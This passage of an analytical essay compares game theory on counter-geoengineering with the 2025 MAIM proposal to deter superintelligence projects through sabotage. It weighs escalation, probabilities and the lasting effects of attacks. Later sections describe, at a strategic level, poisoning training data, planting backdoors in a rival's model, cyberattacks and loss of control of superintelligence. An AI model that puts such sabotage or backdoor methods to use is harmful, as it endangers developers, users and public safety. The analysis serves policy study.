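In the results so far, a degree of warming costs the same as a degree of cooling. Heyen and colleagues also let the costs differ. B still starts warming at the same threshold, since the first small amount costs almost nothing in either case. But if warming is more expensive, B does less of it, A needs less cooling to overcome it, and the world ends up cooler.

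In the 2019 model, joint deployment has its best prospects when countering costs about five times as much as cooling, and the moratorium when it costs about a fifth as much. Very large cost differences in either direction make a clash more likely.

The worked example helps explain this. If countering costs five times as much, the clash payoffs are about −11 for A and −13.4 for B. A would then rather clash than accept a moratorium, which would give it −20.25. But A still prefers the deployment treaty, at −7.81, to a clash, and so does B, so they sign it and there is no tie to break. If countering costs a fifth as much, a clash would give A about −53 and B only −7. A would then accept any agreement, so B can hold out for the moratorium.

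In this example, joint deployment is the only stable treaty when countering costs between about 1.5 and 20 times as much as cooling. Above that range, A does well enough in a clash to refuse any compromise, and the outcome is almost the same as with a free driver. A fairly weak counter-measure therefore does more good than a strong one, because it can make A negotiate over the amount of cooling without letting B insist on none.

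Real counter-measures may be too weak even for this. If they all achieved as little for their cost as the methane releases de Bolle and Kolemen proposed, the free driver would have little to fear.

### More than two countries

With several countries, those that want more cooling than they expect to get will cool, and the rest will warm if they can. Heyen and colleagues worked through a case in which one country wants strong cooling and six want moderate cooling. As in the two-country model, strong disagreement produces a free driver when counter-geoengineering is unavailable, but a clash when it is available. The prospect of a clash again makes the would-be free driver willing to accept a moratorium, even at intermediate levels of disagreement.

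A treaty to deploy jointly is harder to arrange among seven countries. Every member's preferences count equally in setting the temperature, so the country that wants strong cooling would face six others that want less. Smaller coalitions are easier to form, and counter-geoengineering considerably widens the range of conditions in which the free driver and some of the others would agree to deploy together without the rest. To keep the problem manageable, Heyen and colleagues allowed only one coalition and did not let it warm the planet, so the model cannot produce a contest between rival alliances.

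The finding that a clash always lowers the combined payoff holds only for two countries. With five or more countries, Heyen and colleagues found exceptions, mainly where one country wants far more cooling than the rest and the benefits of intervention are low relative to its costs. In these cases, even an expensive clash can be better than letting one country set the temperature for everyone.

*Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues, 2020) tested the free driver and the clash in a laboratory. Teams of two represented countries, though the instructions never mentioned the climate. Each team received 150 tokens per round and could spend 4 tokens to move a group total by one unit. It lost 10 tokens for each unit between the final total and its ideal, which was 2, 6 or 10. In the main part of the experiment, six teams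 played together, two at each ideal.

When teams could only raise the total, it averaged 9.8, close to the free-driver prediction of 10, and the groups earned 82% of their maximum joint earnings. When teams could also lower the total, it averaged 5.97, close to the best value of 6, but the groups earned only 34% of the maximum, about half the predicted amount.

The teams spent less on opposing each other than the theory predicted. They lost so much because the total kept swinging from round to round. It was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of cases, zero or below in about 23%, and 15 or more in about 16%. These percentages are rough because there were only six groups in each condition, but the shortfall is large.

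Heyen and colleagues assume that every country knows the others' preferences and correctly predicts their choices, so in their model the temperature stays steady during a clash. The teams in the experiment also knew each other's preferences but still could not predict each other's choices. A clash between real governments might therefore bring erratic temperatures as well as high spending. However, the teams had no option to sign a treaty, so the experiment cannot show whether the danger would have persuaded them to do so.

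### Paying for agreement

In the worked example, A refuses the deployment treaty when it has no clash to fear, although signing would lower its payoff by only 1.06 points and raise B's by 6.67. If B could pay A any amount between those two figures, both would be better off and they would not need counter-geoengineering. When B is holding out for a moratorium, A would gain 12.44 from joint deployment and B would lose 5.33, so A could compensate B and still be better off.

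Heyen and colleagues exclude such payments because governments often find them politically unacceptable. The disappointing moratorium therefore depends on both this exclusion and the tie-breaking rule.

Allowing payments might help less than the arithmetic implies. Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues (2023), in *Governing Climate Geoengineering*, ran a similar laboratory game in which teams could pay others to change their effort. In theory, payments could have brought the groups to the best outcome, but the improvement was modest. Many teams made offers that one side had no reason to want, and some teams rejected offers that would have benefited them. Even in a simplified version with only a few possible offers, payments occurred 48% of the time between two teams and 28% among six.

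Ghidoni and colleagues did not allow counter-geoengineering, so the teams that wanted less cooling could offer money but could not threaten to counteract the cooling. A country facing a clash might take an offer more seriously. But if teams that know each other's payoffs often fail to agree on a price, governments that have to guess those payoffs are unlikely to find it easier.

### Who moves first

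Heyen and colleagues point out that the 2018 veto depends on B choosing last. They assign payoffs to the same game that lead to a clash if both countries must choose at the same time. With these payoffs, A is better off cooling whatever B does, because A prefers having its cooling canceled to being warmed with no cooling at all. B expects A to cool and therefore warms.

For this to happen, B must be able to warm the planet before A has cooled it. B can do that by countervailing but not by neutralizing, since it cannot remove particles that A hasn't released. Simultaneous moves therefore fit countervailing better, while neutralizing fits a sequence in which A moves first. In the 2019 model, B never warms the planet by more than A cools it, so either kind of counter-measure could produce the predicted amounts, but the order of events would probably differ.

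The results of the worked example change considerably if A moves first, knowing that B will offset part of its cooling. A then cools by 2.6°C, less than half as much as in the simultaneous clash, and B warms by 2.1°C. The payoffs are about −19.1 for A and −3.3 for B. A now refuses the moratorium, which would give it −20.25, and B refuses the deployment treaty, which would give it −5.58. Neither treaty is stable, and the combined payoff of −22.4 is worse than with a free driver.

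So moving first does not restore the complete veto that Parker and colleagues described, at least with these numbers. In their game, A could only choose whether to cool. Here, A can cool by a small amount, and B finds it worthwhile to cancel only part of that cooling. How much a counter-measure restrains A therefore depends on what each side can observe before it acts, and the same question will arise with AI projects.

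Heyen and colleagues also model a single period, so the countries cannot test each other's resolve or learn from experience. Temperature is the only climate effect the countries care about, but changes in rainfall could make their disagreement worse or milder. Particles might also damage health or the ozone layer, and the damage from cooling and warming agents might add up even when their effects on temperature cancel. Heyen and colleagues therefore suspect that their model understates the harm from a clash.

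### Agreements that have to last

A one-period model cannot represent a government that signs a treaty and later breaks it. Bas and Mahajan studied what happens when countries face the same choice repeatedly. They confirmed that countries with different preferences may waste a great deal on opposing interventions, and that repetition can let them cooperate and avoid the waste.

In *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements*, Lehmann (2023) simplified the 2019 model to study how stable such cooperation would be. In Lehmann's version, each country suffers from the risk created by everyone's interventions, including its own, rather than paying for deployment directly. A number *z* measures how serious countries think that risk is. In one example, a country wants two degrees of cooling, its rival wants one degree of warming, and *z* is 1. Without an agreement, the first cools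 by 5/3 of a degree and the second warms by 4/3, so their interventions total three degrees and produce a net cooling of a third of a degree.

The two countries could reach the same temperature as in the clash, without the wasted effort, by cooling a sixth of a degree each. Lehmann found that this is the most stable agreement they can make. If either country breaks it, both return to the clash forever.

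Whether the countries keep the agreement depends on how much they care about the future. A country that cheats does better in the first period and worse in later ones. The agreement holds if countries give an expected loss in the next period at least a certain fraction of the weight they give an equal loss today. This fraction is 0.2 when *z* is 1 and about 0.31 when *z* is 10. Lehmann calculated these values numerically, but algebra gives the formula *z*/(3*z* + 2), which never exceeds one-third.

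The countries' preferences do not appear in it. If *D* is the distance between the two preferred temperatures, cheating raises a country's payoff by *D*²/(4(*z* + 1)) in the first period, and the clash then lowers it by *D*²/(2*z*) in each later period. Stronger disagreement increases the gain from cheating and the later losses in the same proportion, so *D* cancels out.

In the 2019 model by Heyen and colleagues, the level of disagreement largely determines whether the countries clash, deploy together or abstain. In Lehmann's model, it doesn't affect whether the best available agreement can last. The results differ partly because Lehmann's countries interact repeatedly and partly because they have more agreements to choose from, since they can settle on any temperature. In the earlier worked example, A and B could agree to cool by 0.8°C each and reach the clash temperature of −1.6°C. Their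 combined payoff would be −13.46 (−8.73 for A and −4.73 for B), almost as good as under the deployment treaty.

Lehmann's result does not explain why the countries would choose this agreement over one that favors one of them more. B would still prefer a moratorium and might hold out for it. The result also assumes that both countries see the risk as equally serious and weigh the future in the same way. Lehmann worries that agreements will be less stable if people think geoengineering is very dangerous, because the clash that follows a broken agreement would be milder and so less of a punishment. By the formula, however, this effect is limited, since a government that gave next year's losses at least half the weight of this year's would keep the agreement at any level of perceived risk.

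Instead of counteracting the cooling, other states might punish the country responsible, for example with sanctions. In *Strategic Logic of Unilateral Climate Intervention*, another game-theoretic study, the chance that a government acts alone depends partly on how sensitive it is to such punishment. Heyen and colleagues leave this out, although sanctions could restrain a free driver without counter-geoengineering or add to the losses from a clash.

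Punishment requires someone to notice the violation and know who committed it. Lehmann assumes that cheating is always visible and warns that the incentives would change radically if it were not. Bas and Mahajan found that cooperation becomes less attractive when it is hard to monitor interventions or identify who carried them out. Counter-geoengineering might be easier to hide than geoengineering. A fleet of high-altitude aircraft would be hard to conceal, but a large gas producer that wanted to offset some of the cooling could perhaps pass off its methane as pipeline leaks.

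## The 2025 proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI. They foresee a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which a state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect them to sabotage the attempt. They expect states to intervene before a rival builds superintelligence, because a state may have no chance to respond afterwards. In the climate models, by contrast, a state can wait until a rival's cooling starts and still cancel some or all of it.

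### Why they call it the default

A government has reason to stop a rival's project under either of the two dangers described earlier, that the rival will keep control of its superintelligence or that it will lose control of it. The government therefore doesn't have to work out which is more likely. The argument has less force for a government that expects neither, perhaps because it thinks advanced AI will give its owner only a modest and temporary lead.

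Promises of good behavior would probably not reassure rival states. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give the example of Russia, which would take no comfort from an American assurance that a superintelligence was for peaceful use. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could break its promises, and nobody could punish it.

They most want states to deter fully automated AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion". In the podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks imagined a company with about 200 human researchers that acquires 100,000 AI researchers, each working 100 times as fast as a person. That would be equivalent to ten million people, or 50,000 times the original staff. Progress would speed up by less than that, because the AI researchers would have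 to share a limited number of chips for their experiments. But even a much smaller speedup could turn a lead of a few months into one that a rival could not close.

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default regime because they think states already have the motive and means for sabotage and could begin without a treaty. Hendrycks said in the podcast that he was describing a situation that might arise later, once more decision-makers took powerful AI seriously. He did not claim that China was already thinking this way.

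The threats can also be mutual, unlike in the climate game, where A has the project and B has the counter-measure. The United States and China could each be both builder and saboteur. Russia would mostly be a saboteur, since it has little AI development of its own to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country in Russia's position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

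### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues describe five kinds of action, in ascending order of severity:

1. Espionage, to learn what a rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage of the project.
3. Overt cyberattacks.
4. Kinetic attacks, meaning physical destruction by armed force.
5. Broader hostilities, which extend beyond the AI project.

The milder threats in MAIM resemble neutralizing in the climate case, because they undo the rival's work without an open attack. Parker and colleagues excluded the destruction of equipment from counter-geoengineering, whereas in MAIM the possibility of destruction backs up the milder threats.

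The coauthors have emphasized this possibility differently. Hendrycks called kinetic strikes "pretty needless" in the podcast. Three months later, Fortune (2025) reported a speech in which Schmidt imagined a competitor six months behind the United States. A gap that small would allow a stable balance in most contests, but if AI progress became steep enough, the competitor might never catch up. Schmidt said it would then have to consider bombing its opponent's data centers. The two positions are compatible if the milder methods work. If they do not, as *Against racing to AGI* points out, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable.

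An escalation ladder also lets a state show that it is serious before it does anything drastic. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action, so the United States might take a purely verbal threat for a bluff. A cyberattack would be harder to dismiss and would still leave time to negotiate. But if the target mistook covert sabotage for a technical fault, it would not recognize the warning, and the sabotage might delay that project without deterring the next one.

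### Measures to keep the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues think states should manage how this contest develops, and they propose several measures to reduce the chance that sabotage leads to war.

Under the proposal, rivals should communicate the thresholds at which they would act and the steps they would take. They should also distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, so that a company running a consumer chatbot does not become a target. Without this distinction, a state that gave up its bid for superintelligence could still be sabotaged, so it would have less reason to give it up.

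Hendrycks recommends putting data centers in remote places, which he compares to "city avoidance" in nuclear strategy, the practice of aiming weapons at military bases instead of cities. If a data center shares its electricity supply with a city, an attack on that supply also harms the city's residents, and their government is more likely to escalate.

The most unusual recommendation is that states should not fortify their AI projects against sabotage, although governments normally want to protect assets worth many billions of dollars. If a state made its project invulnerable, its rivals would lose their milder options and might attack while they still could. Hendrycks also argues that security strong enough to keep out a superpower would take years to build and would make AI companies less competitive.

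Barnett and Scher (2025) observe in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that deterrence by sabotage largely requires security strong enough to keep advanced AI from non-state actors but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage each other's projects. It is unclear whether any company could achieve this balance, since a skilled criminal group may also be able to exploit a weakness left open for a foreign intelligence service.

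Finally, rivals could inspect each other's projects and build joint off-switches to shut down dangerous development. Hendrycks cites the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory, as evidence that rivals sometimes accept less secrecy in return for stability. Inspection would reduce the need for espionage, and joint off-switches would reduce the need for sabotage.

### A standoff that should end

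Hendrycks and colleagues intend the standoff to be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja say they hope to prevent destabilizing AI development "for some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify.

In the meantime the countries would continue to compete. Hendrycks mentions robotics, drones and AI chips as possible areas. They would refuse only to let one state reach superintelligence alone. He thinks that much later they might permit a project with clear benefit-sharing or some multilateral control.

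In the terms of the 2019 climate model, MAIM would begin as a moratorium without a treaty and might end in something like a deployment treaty. Heyen and colleagues assumed that countries choose between a moratorium and a deployment treaty before acting. Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage has to hold until rivals move from the first to the second, and each might try to build a superintelligence in secret before then. How many years they need is uncertain, because it depends partly on how long it takes to learn to control a superintelligence.

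### The difference from nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks said in the podcast with Frazier and colleagues that he chose the acronym MAIM largely to allude to mutual assured destruction, and that the two differ in many ways.

Mutual assured destruction deters states from using nuclear weapons but not from having them. A small model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how this works. Suppose a state could gain *V* from a first strike that destroyed its enemy's arsenal. The strike succeeds with probability π and costs *I* to carry out. If it fails, retaliation does damage *D*. The state is indifferent between striking and waiting when

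π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = 0,

so the prize has to be at least

*V** = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

for a strike to be worthwhile. Let *D* be 100 and *I* be 1. If the strike has an even chance of success, the prize must be worth 102. If the chance is only 5%, it must be worth 1,920. As the enemy's ability to retaliate becomes more secure, hardly any prize is large enough. The model also treats waiting as safe, since a state that doesn't strike keeps what it has.

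In the same model's version of the race to AGI, waiting is unsafe and retaliation is impossible. If the leader builds an AI that obeys it, the leader dominates the follower completely. If the AI does not obey, both suffer the full catastrophe. The follower therefore cannot deter the leader by threatening to punish it afterward.

This is a good reason not to copy nuclear deterrence directly, but not an objection to MAIM, which relies on stopping the project before anyone wins. The assumption of complete domination is also debatable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. If he is right, the follower could still retaliate, and would have less reason to risk a war over the leader's AI project.

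MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in that it is more stable when each side's AI project could not survive an attack, because neither side can then expect to finish alone. Nuclear deterrence is more stable when each side's weapons can survive, since neither side then feels pressure to use them early.

### What changed in September 2025

Hendrycks and Khoja wrote their essay to answer critics, and Khoja later suggested that it might argue for AI deterrence better than the original paper. They keep the central claim about incentives, but they move further from the nuclear analogy. The conclusion of the March paper still spoke of a "retaliatory response" to a bid for dominance. The September essay says that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, and compares it with American action to preempt Iran's nuclear program. (That comparison fits the logic of prevention but gives little reassurance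 about the risks, since Iran did not have nuclear weapons with which to respond.)

Proponents of the 2025 proposal also argue that sabotage can deter a project even if the saboteur is unknown. A state considering a superintelligence project can weigh the risk of sabotage even if it would never find out who was responsible. This seems right for deterrence by denial. Attribution still matters for bargaining, because a state that wants the sabotage to stop has to know whose demands to meet.

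The meaning of "MAIM" also changed, less obviously. In March, it referred to the default regime. In September, Hendrycks and Khoja describe the default as unstructured preemption, and say that stabilizing measures could turn this into the deterrence framework they call MAIM. If states attacked each other's AI projects without warning or restraint, that would confirm their view of the incentives, but it would not be MAIM in the later sense, which is the one they recommend.

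Their most important concession concerns what counts as success. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND had objected that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by suffering sabotage, since it loses the program either way, so it might as well continue and hope to succeed. Under the condition derived earlier for solar geoengineering, a state goes ahead if the probability of sabotage is below *G*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain from success and *L* is the additional loss from a failed attempt. Suppose a government valued dominance at $10 trillion and expected sabotage to cost it $500 billion. It would continue unless it thought sabotage was at least 95% likely to succeed. If *L* were close to zero, as Rehman and colleagues suggest, almost no threat of sabotage would deter it.

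Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. The threat might push a determined rival toward less dangerous methods, or force it to spend money on protection instead of research. If the rival fortified its project and refused to negotiate, others would at least learn something about its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a state expecting this response would continue regardless. In terms of the condition above, they argue that escalating measures raise *L*. These measures probably would, but part of the additional loss would come from punishment and the danger of a wider conflict, so MAIM would no longer rely on denial alone.

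Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja apply those words to the pursuit of total dominance and regard the sabotage as self-defense. They admit that few people yet see building a superintelligence as a grave escalation, but expect this to change as governments come to understand the danger. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

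### Prediction and recommendation

Delaney distinguishes descriptive MAIM from normative MAIM, and a person can accept the first without the second. Descriptive MAIM is the claim that threats or acts of sabotage will stop a state from developing superintelligence alone. Normative MAIM is the claim that slow, parallel development under the threat of sabotage is the safest realistic path, and that people should try to bring it about.

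Much of what Hendrycks and colleagues write about Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) describes what rivals would do anyway, and they deny that they are advocating attacks. But they do recommend measures to stabilize MAIM, and in the TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt present it as part of a strategy for the United States. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund has also urged policymakers to "put this strategy into action".

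Whether the recommendation is good depends on the alternatives. Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compared a regime they call Threat of Sabotage, which they describe as similar to MAIM, with three others. Under an "off switch and halt", countries would coordinate to build the ability to stop frontier AI, then use it. A US national project would race for unilateral control, and a light-touch approach would leave development mostly to companies. "Lock-in" means that harmful conditions become permanent, for example under a stable global dictatorship.

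| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are judgments by two researchers who favor a halt. Taken at face value, they support MAIM over an American race for dominance, since the threat of sabotage is no worse on any risk and better on two, but they do not support MAIM over a halt. Hendrycks and Khoja would probably answer that a halt is impossible without some means of enforcing it, and that the capacity for sabotage provides one.

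Compared with the light-touch approach, MAIM carries a higher risk of war but lower risks of misuse and loss of control. Delaney thinks reasonable people could disagree about this trade, depending on how bad they think a nuclear war would be, how much a delay would help make AI safe, and how they value a future shared with China compared with one dominated by the United States. Someone who prefers MAIM would leave data centers somewhat exposed, while someone who prefers an American race would harden them and promise severe retaliation for any attack.

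### How likely the prediction is

Delaney breaks the descriptive claim into three premises, each of which assumes the earlier ones are true. He treats the United States as the builder and China as the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed.

| Premise | Delaney's credence | Main support | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects near-total disempowerment if the US alone develops superintelligence | About 70% | China will watch US progress closely | The idea may seem too speculative to Chinese leaders |
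| China sabotages US development | About 60% | States will take large risks to protect their sovereignty | China may fear escalation or expect to catch up |
| The US backs down | About 60% | Americans would rather avoid a major war than gain dominance | US leaders may see backing down as weakness |

Multiplying the three gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%. Delaney says this treats the premises as "largely independent", but the calculation doesn't need that assumption, because the probability that three things all happen is always the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given both.

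The calculation works only if each later figure is conditional on the earlier ones. The last 60% should be Delaney's estimate for a world in which China already feared disempowerment and had carried out effective sabotage. China would have shown both ability and resolve in that world, so the figure might reasonably be higher than an estimate based on American behavior alone. If it were 80%, the product would be about 34%. If the three figures were instead unconditional, the combined probability could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

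A larger problem is that Delaney's description of the 25% doesn't fit his definitions. He counts the second premise as true only if Chinese attacks delay American AI development by at least six months, so the first two premises already give a 42% chance of such a delay, whatever the United States does next. He describes the 25% as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months, but it is better understood as the chance that China causes such a delay and the United States then backs down.

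Delaney recognizes that the United States might choose not to race because it expects sabotage, but the 25% product of his probabilities does not include this possibility. It would be the most successful form of deterrence, since China would have no reason to attack, and it would make the second premise false. This happens in the game that Parker and colleagues analyzed, where B's threat works and B never carries it out. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* likewise says that the threat alone could be sufficient. If Delaney's other figures are right, the total probability that MAIM restrains the United States should therefore be higher than 25%.

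His third premise also adds a move that the climate game lacks. After B cancels the cooling in that game, the game ends. Here, the United States can respond to sabotage by escalating, so China has to consider its response before acting. Suppose China gives disempowerment a value of 0 and a negotiated slowdown a value of 1, and war is worse than disempowerment by an amount *w*. If the United States backs down with probability 0.6 and otherwise goes to war, sabotage is worth

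0.6 − 0.4*w*

to China. It is better than accepting disempowerment only if *w* is less than 1.5. A government that thought a nuclear war was ten times as bad would not take the risk, even if it was sure that it would otherwise be disempowered. Milder sabotage would be less likely to cause a war, which is why China would probably start there.

One reader commenting on Delaney's essay put the premises at 90%, 95% and 70%, which multiply to about 60%. This total is not comparable with Delaney's, because the 95% covers low-level sabotage of any kind, without the six-month condition. The same reader expected persistent cyberattacks that would delay superintelligence by a few years at most. Another reader thought 70% was too high for the first premise, since Chinese technology companies would probably tell China's leaders that the country was only slightly behind.

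### What governments have said

No government appears to have publicly adopted or rejected MAIM. American statements have mostly favored a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Hendrycks later said such a program would be extremely escalatory. According to the opinion article *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (Common Dreams, 2026), an executive order of November 2025 compared the country's task in AI to the Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

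These statements suggest that fear of sabotage is not yet shaping what American leaders say about AI. They do not show that a threat of sabotage would fail, because no rival is known to have made one openly. If MAIM is the default, it has yet to take effect, and a state that wants to deter an American project will have to make its threat known.

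## Whether sabotage can stop an AI project and keep it stopped

In the 2018 game, B can respond to A's cooling with an equal and opposite effect, and A holds back because it expects this. A state that wants to stop a rival's superintelligence can't counter it this way and has to sabotage the project itself, which makes the threat harder to carry out and the result less certain to last.

### Nothing cancels an AI

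In the model by Heyen and colleagues, B can offset three degrees of cooling with three degrees of warming from its own territory, because temperature changes add up. B cannot offset a rival's AI capability this way, because building its own AI would add a second AI and leave the first in place.

Whether a second AI helps B depends on which danger B fears. If B fears domination, its concern is the gap between the two sides, which it can narrow by building faster or by stealing. A trained AI model consists largely of files of numbers, called weights, which a thief can copy. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, think China could very likely steal an American model and could stay competitive that way even if its own industry fell behind. One commenter on their essay suggested counting theft as a form of sabotage, since it reduces the leader's advantage.

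If B instead fears that somebody will lose control of a superintelligence, a second project increases the danger, as if the only response to unwanted cooling were more cooling. A state that fears both dangers can't use its own project to reduce one without increasing the other.

The remaining option is to attack A's project, which falls outside counter-geoengineering as Parker and colleagues defined it. Even covert tampering is only partly like neutralizing, because a neutralizing agent acts on particles that have already left A's aircraft and are drifting over everyone, while an AI saboteur has to get into A's computers, power supply or workforce. The milder forms of AI sabotage belong with the "gray zone" methods that Parker and colleagues think states might try before force.

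### Whether the players have the right preferences

The veto in the 2018 game also depends on three assumptions about what A and B want. All three are less secure for AI.

The game requires A to prefer an unopposed project to no project. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a race is in nobody's interest, not even the likely winner's. It presents the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2, and holding back alone 0. The paper argues that these payoffs leave out much of the danger to the winner and overstate the prize. If A's government agreed, B would have nothing to deter. But the game depends on what A's leaders believe, and those who talk of winning the race evidently expect to gain from it.

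B has to prefer sabotaging its rival's project to leaving it unopposed, and it might not if it expected to stay close behind. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China was about six months behind the United States from 2022 to 2025, and think the gap might never grow large enough to threaten China. A commenter on their essay agreed that a small, stable gap would weaken the incentive for sabotage, but doubted that the gap would stay small once AI research was automated.

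Because B has to act before the superintelligence exists, it also accepts an immediate risk to prevent a harm that it can only forecast.

The last assumption, and the one most likely to fail, is that both sides prefer no project to a sabotaged one. The RAND objection described earlier implies that A would be roughly indifferent between the two, and A might even do better by trying. A canceled cooling program leaves A with a bill and perhaps an unpleasant contest. A sabotaged AI project might leave A with better models, products it can sell and more knowledgeable researchers. If these gains outweigh A's losses from the attack, A would rather start a project and have it sabotaged than not start one.

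This assumption is also doubtful for B. With geoengineering, B gains nothing when A wastes money on cooling that B then has to cancel. But if B is also in the AI race, it benefits when A wastes billions. B might then want to sabotage A even after A had offered to stop, and if A suspects this, A gains little by stopping.

### How likely sabotage has to be

The condition worked out earlier for an uncertain state A applies here as well. Let *V* be what A gains if nobody stops its project and *L* what it loses if somebody does, both measured against not starting. If *p* is the chance that somebody stops it, A holds back only if

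*p* > *V* / (*V* + *L*).

For example, if *V* = 10 and *L* = 5, the threshold is 10/15, or two-thirds. If A thinks B has a 60% chance of stopping it, the project is worth 1 on average, and A goes ahead. At 70%, the project is worth −0.5. The units are arbitrary, since only the ratio of *V* to *L* affects the threshold.

| Loss if stopped (*L*), with *V* = 10 | Chance of being stopped needed to deter A |
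|---|---|
| 20 | More than 33% |
| 10 | More than 50% |
| 5 | More than 67% |
| 1 | More than 91% |
| 0 or below | No chance is high enough |

The bottom row covers both the RAND objection and the case in which A profits from a failed attempt.

The chance *p* is the chance that B notices the project in time, decides to act and then succeeds. If each of these steps had an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones had happened, *p* would be only 51%. For *p* to reach two-thirds with equal chances at each step, each would have to be about 87%.

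*V* also depends on how likely A is to keep control of what it builds. Suppose A values a superintelligence under its control at 20 and would lose 30 if the AI escaped its control. If A is 80% confident of keeping control, *V* is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = 10, as before. At 70% confidence, *V* falls to 5, and a 50% chance of sabotage is enough to deter A. At 60%, *V* is zero, and A has no reason to start even without a threat of sabotage.

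Evidence that superintelligence is hard to control therefore makes a given threat of sabotage more effective. But the governments that most need deterring are the ones least worried about control. Hendrycks and colleagues think a full-speed attempt to build it would probably end in loss of control, and a government that agreed with them would need little deterring.

### Cost, side effects and duration

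Parker and colleagues also required that a credible countermeasure be cheap relative to the harm it prevents, have tolerable side effects, and last no longer than what it counters.

Judged by money alone, AI sabotage passes the cost test far more easily than the methane scheme did. Hendrycks and colleagues say that one unknown flaw in the messaging program Slack or in the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. The sabotage they suggest as a next step, such as poisoning training data or interfering with the software that handles faulty chips, would also cost very little compared with the harm of being dominated. B would lose more from A's response than from paying for the sabotage.

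Side effects vary enormously with the method. Delaney ranks possible attacks by severity. Cyberattacks and the covert hiring of criminals to cut fiber-optic cables or damage grid connections are near the bottom. Frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers rank higher, and missile strikes higher still. The most severe attacks are nuclear detonations high above the United States, which would send out an electromagnetic pulse and wreck electronics across much of the country. Delaney reports that a few such detonations might set AI development back by years.

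The attacks with tolerable side effects may delay a project only briefly. The attack that would most reliably cause a long delay would also cut off electricity to hundreds of millions of people in a nuclear-armed country, so it fails the second condition as badly as a warming agent that risked mass casualties.

Even quiet tampering could put both sides in more danger. A saboteur who corrupts a training run may not know exactly what they have damaged, and the resulting AI might remain capable but follow its instructions less reliably.

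The duration condition is almost reversed for AI projects, because the target repairs the damage and an attack is more likely to wear off too soon than to last too long. The main exception is theft, since stolen weights can leak. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that dangerous weights, once public, are "irreversibly proliferated". If B stole A's model to close the gap and then lost it to a criminal group, nobody could recall the copies. Among the likelier forms of sabotage, theft is the closest to releasing sulfur hexafluoride, the warming gas that lasts for thousands of years.

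### What survives an attack

The cooling from solar geoengineering fades unless someone keeps adding particles. Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, use a decay rate at which 92% of the particles remain a month after the last flight and about half after eight months. The temperature responds even more slowly because the oceans take time to warm.

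A sudden stop can be dangerous, however. If the particles had been masking a lot of greenhouse warming, temperatures would rise much faster than ecosystems and farmers could adapt, an effect called termination shock. Parker and Irvine suggest that the risk begins once the cooling reaches a few tenths of a degree. Beyond that point, even a state that opposes the program has reason to want it phased out slowly. Phasing out one degree of cooling at 0.2°C per decade would take 50 years.

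Bombing would also be a poor way to end a cooling program. Parker and Irvine expect a large program to use hundreds of aircraft, probably at many airfields around the world. Any state with spare aircraft could resume the flights within a few months, before temperatures had risen much. They assume that the equipment for a very large program would cost about $50 billion, and a great power could afford to replace it. They conclude that no single state could shut the program down if several states were able to deploy.

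An AI project is harder to undo than geoengineering in one way, because its results don't decay, while cooling particles have to be replaced. Developers can keep copies of the weights in several places, and researchers still know what they learned even if their building is destroyed.

But weights are useless without chips to run them on. A fully automated research effort would need a very large amount of computing power throughout, much as cooling needs a continuing supply of particles. Destroying the chips would interrupt the research, although A would keep its latest model and could resume later. Spare chips are also harder to justify than spare aircraft, which can sit in a hangar for years. AI chips go out of date, and a state in a race would want to use every chip it had.

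The permanence of weights can even help the saboteur. Delaney suggests that China might plant a backdoor (hidden behavior that an attacker can trigger later) in an American training run, or claim to have done so. The United States might then be afraid to use the model for military purposes. A backdoor would be copied along with everything else in the model. If A had an older version that it trusted, it could return to that one, but it would lose the work done since then.

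### When the builder can try again

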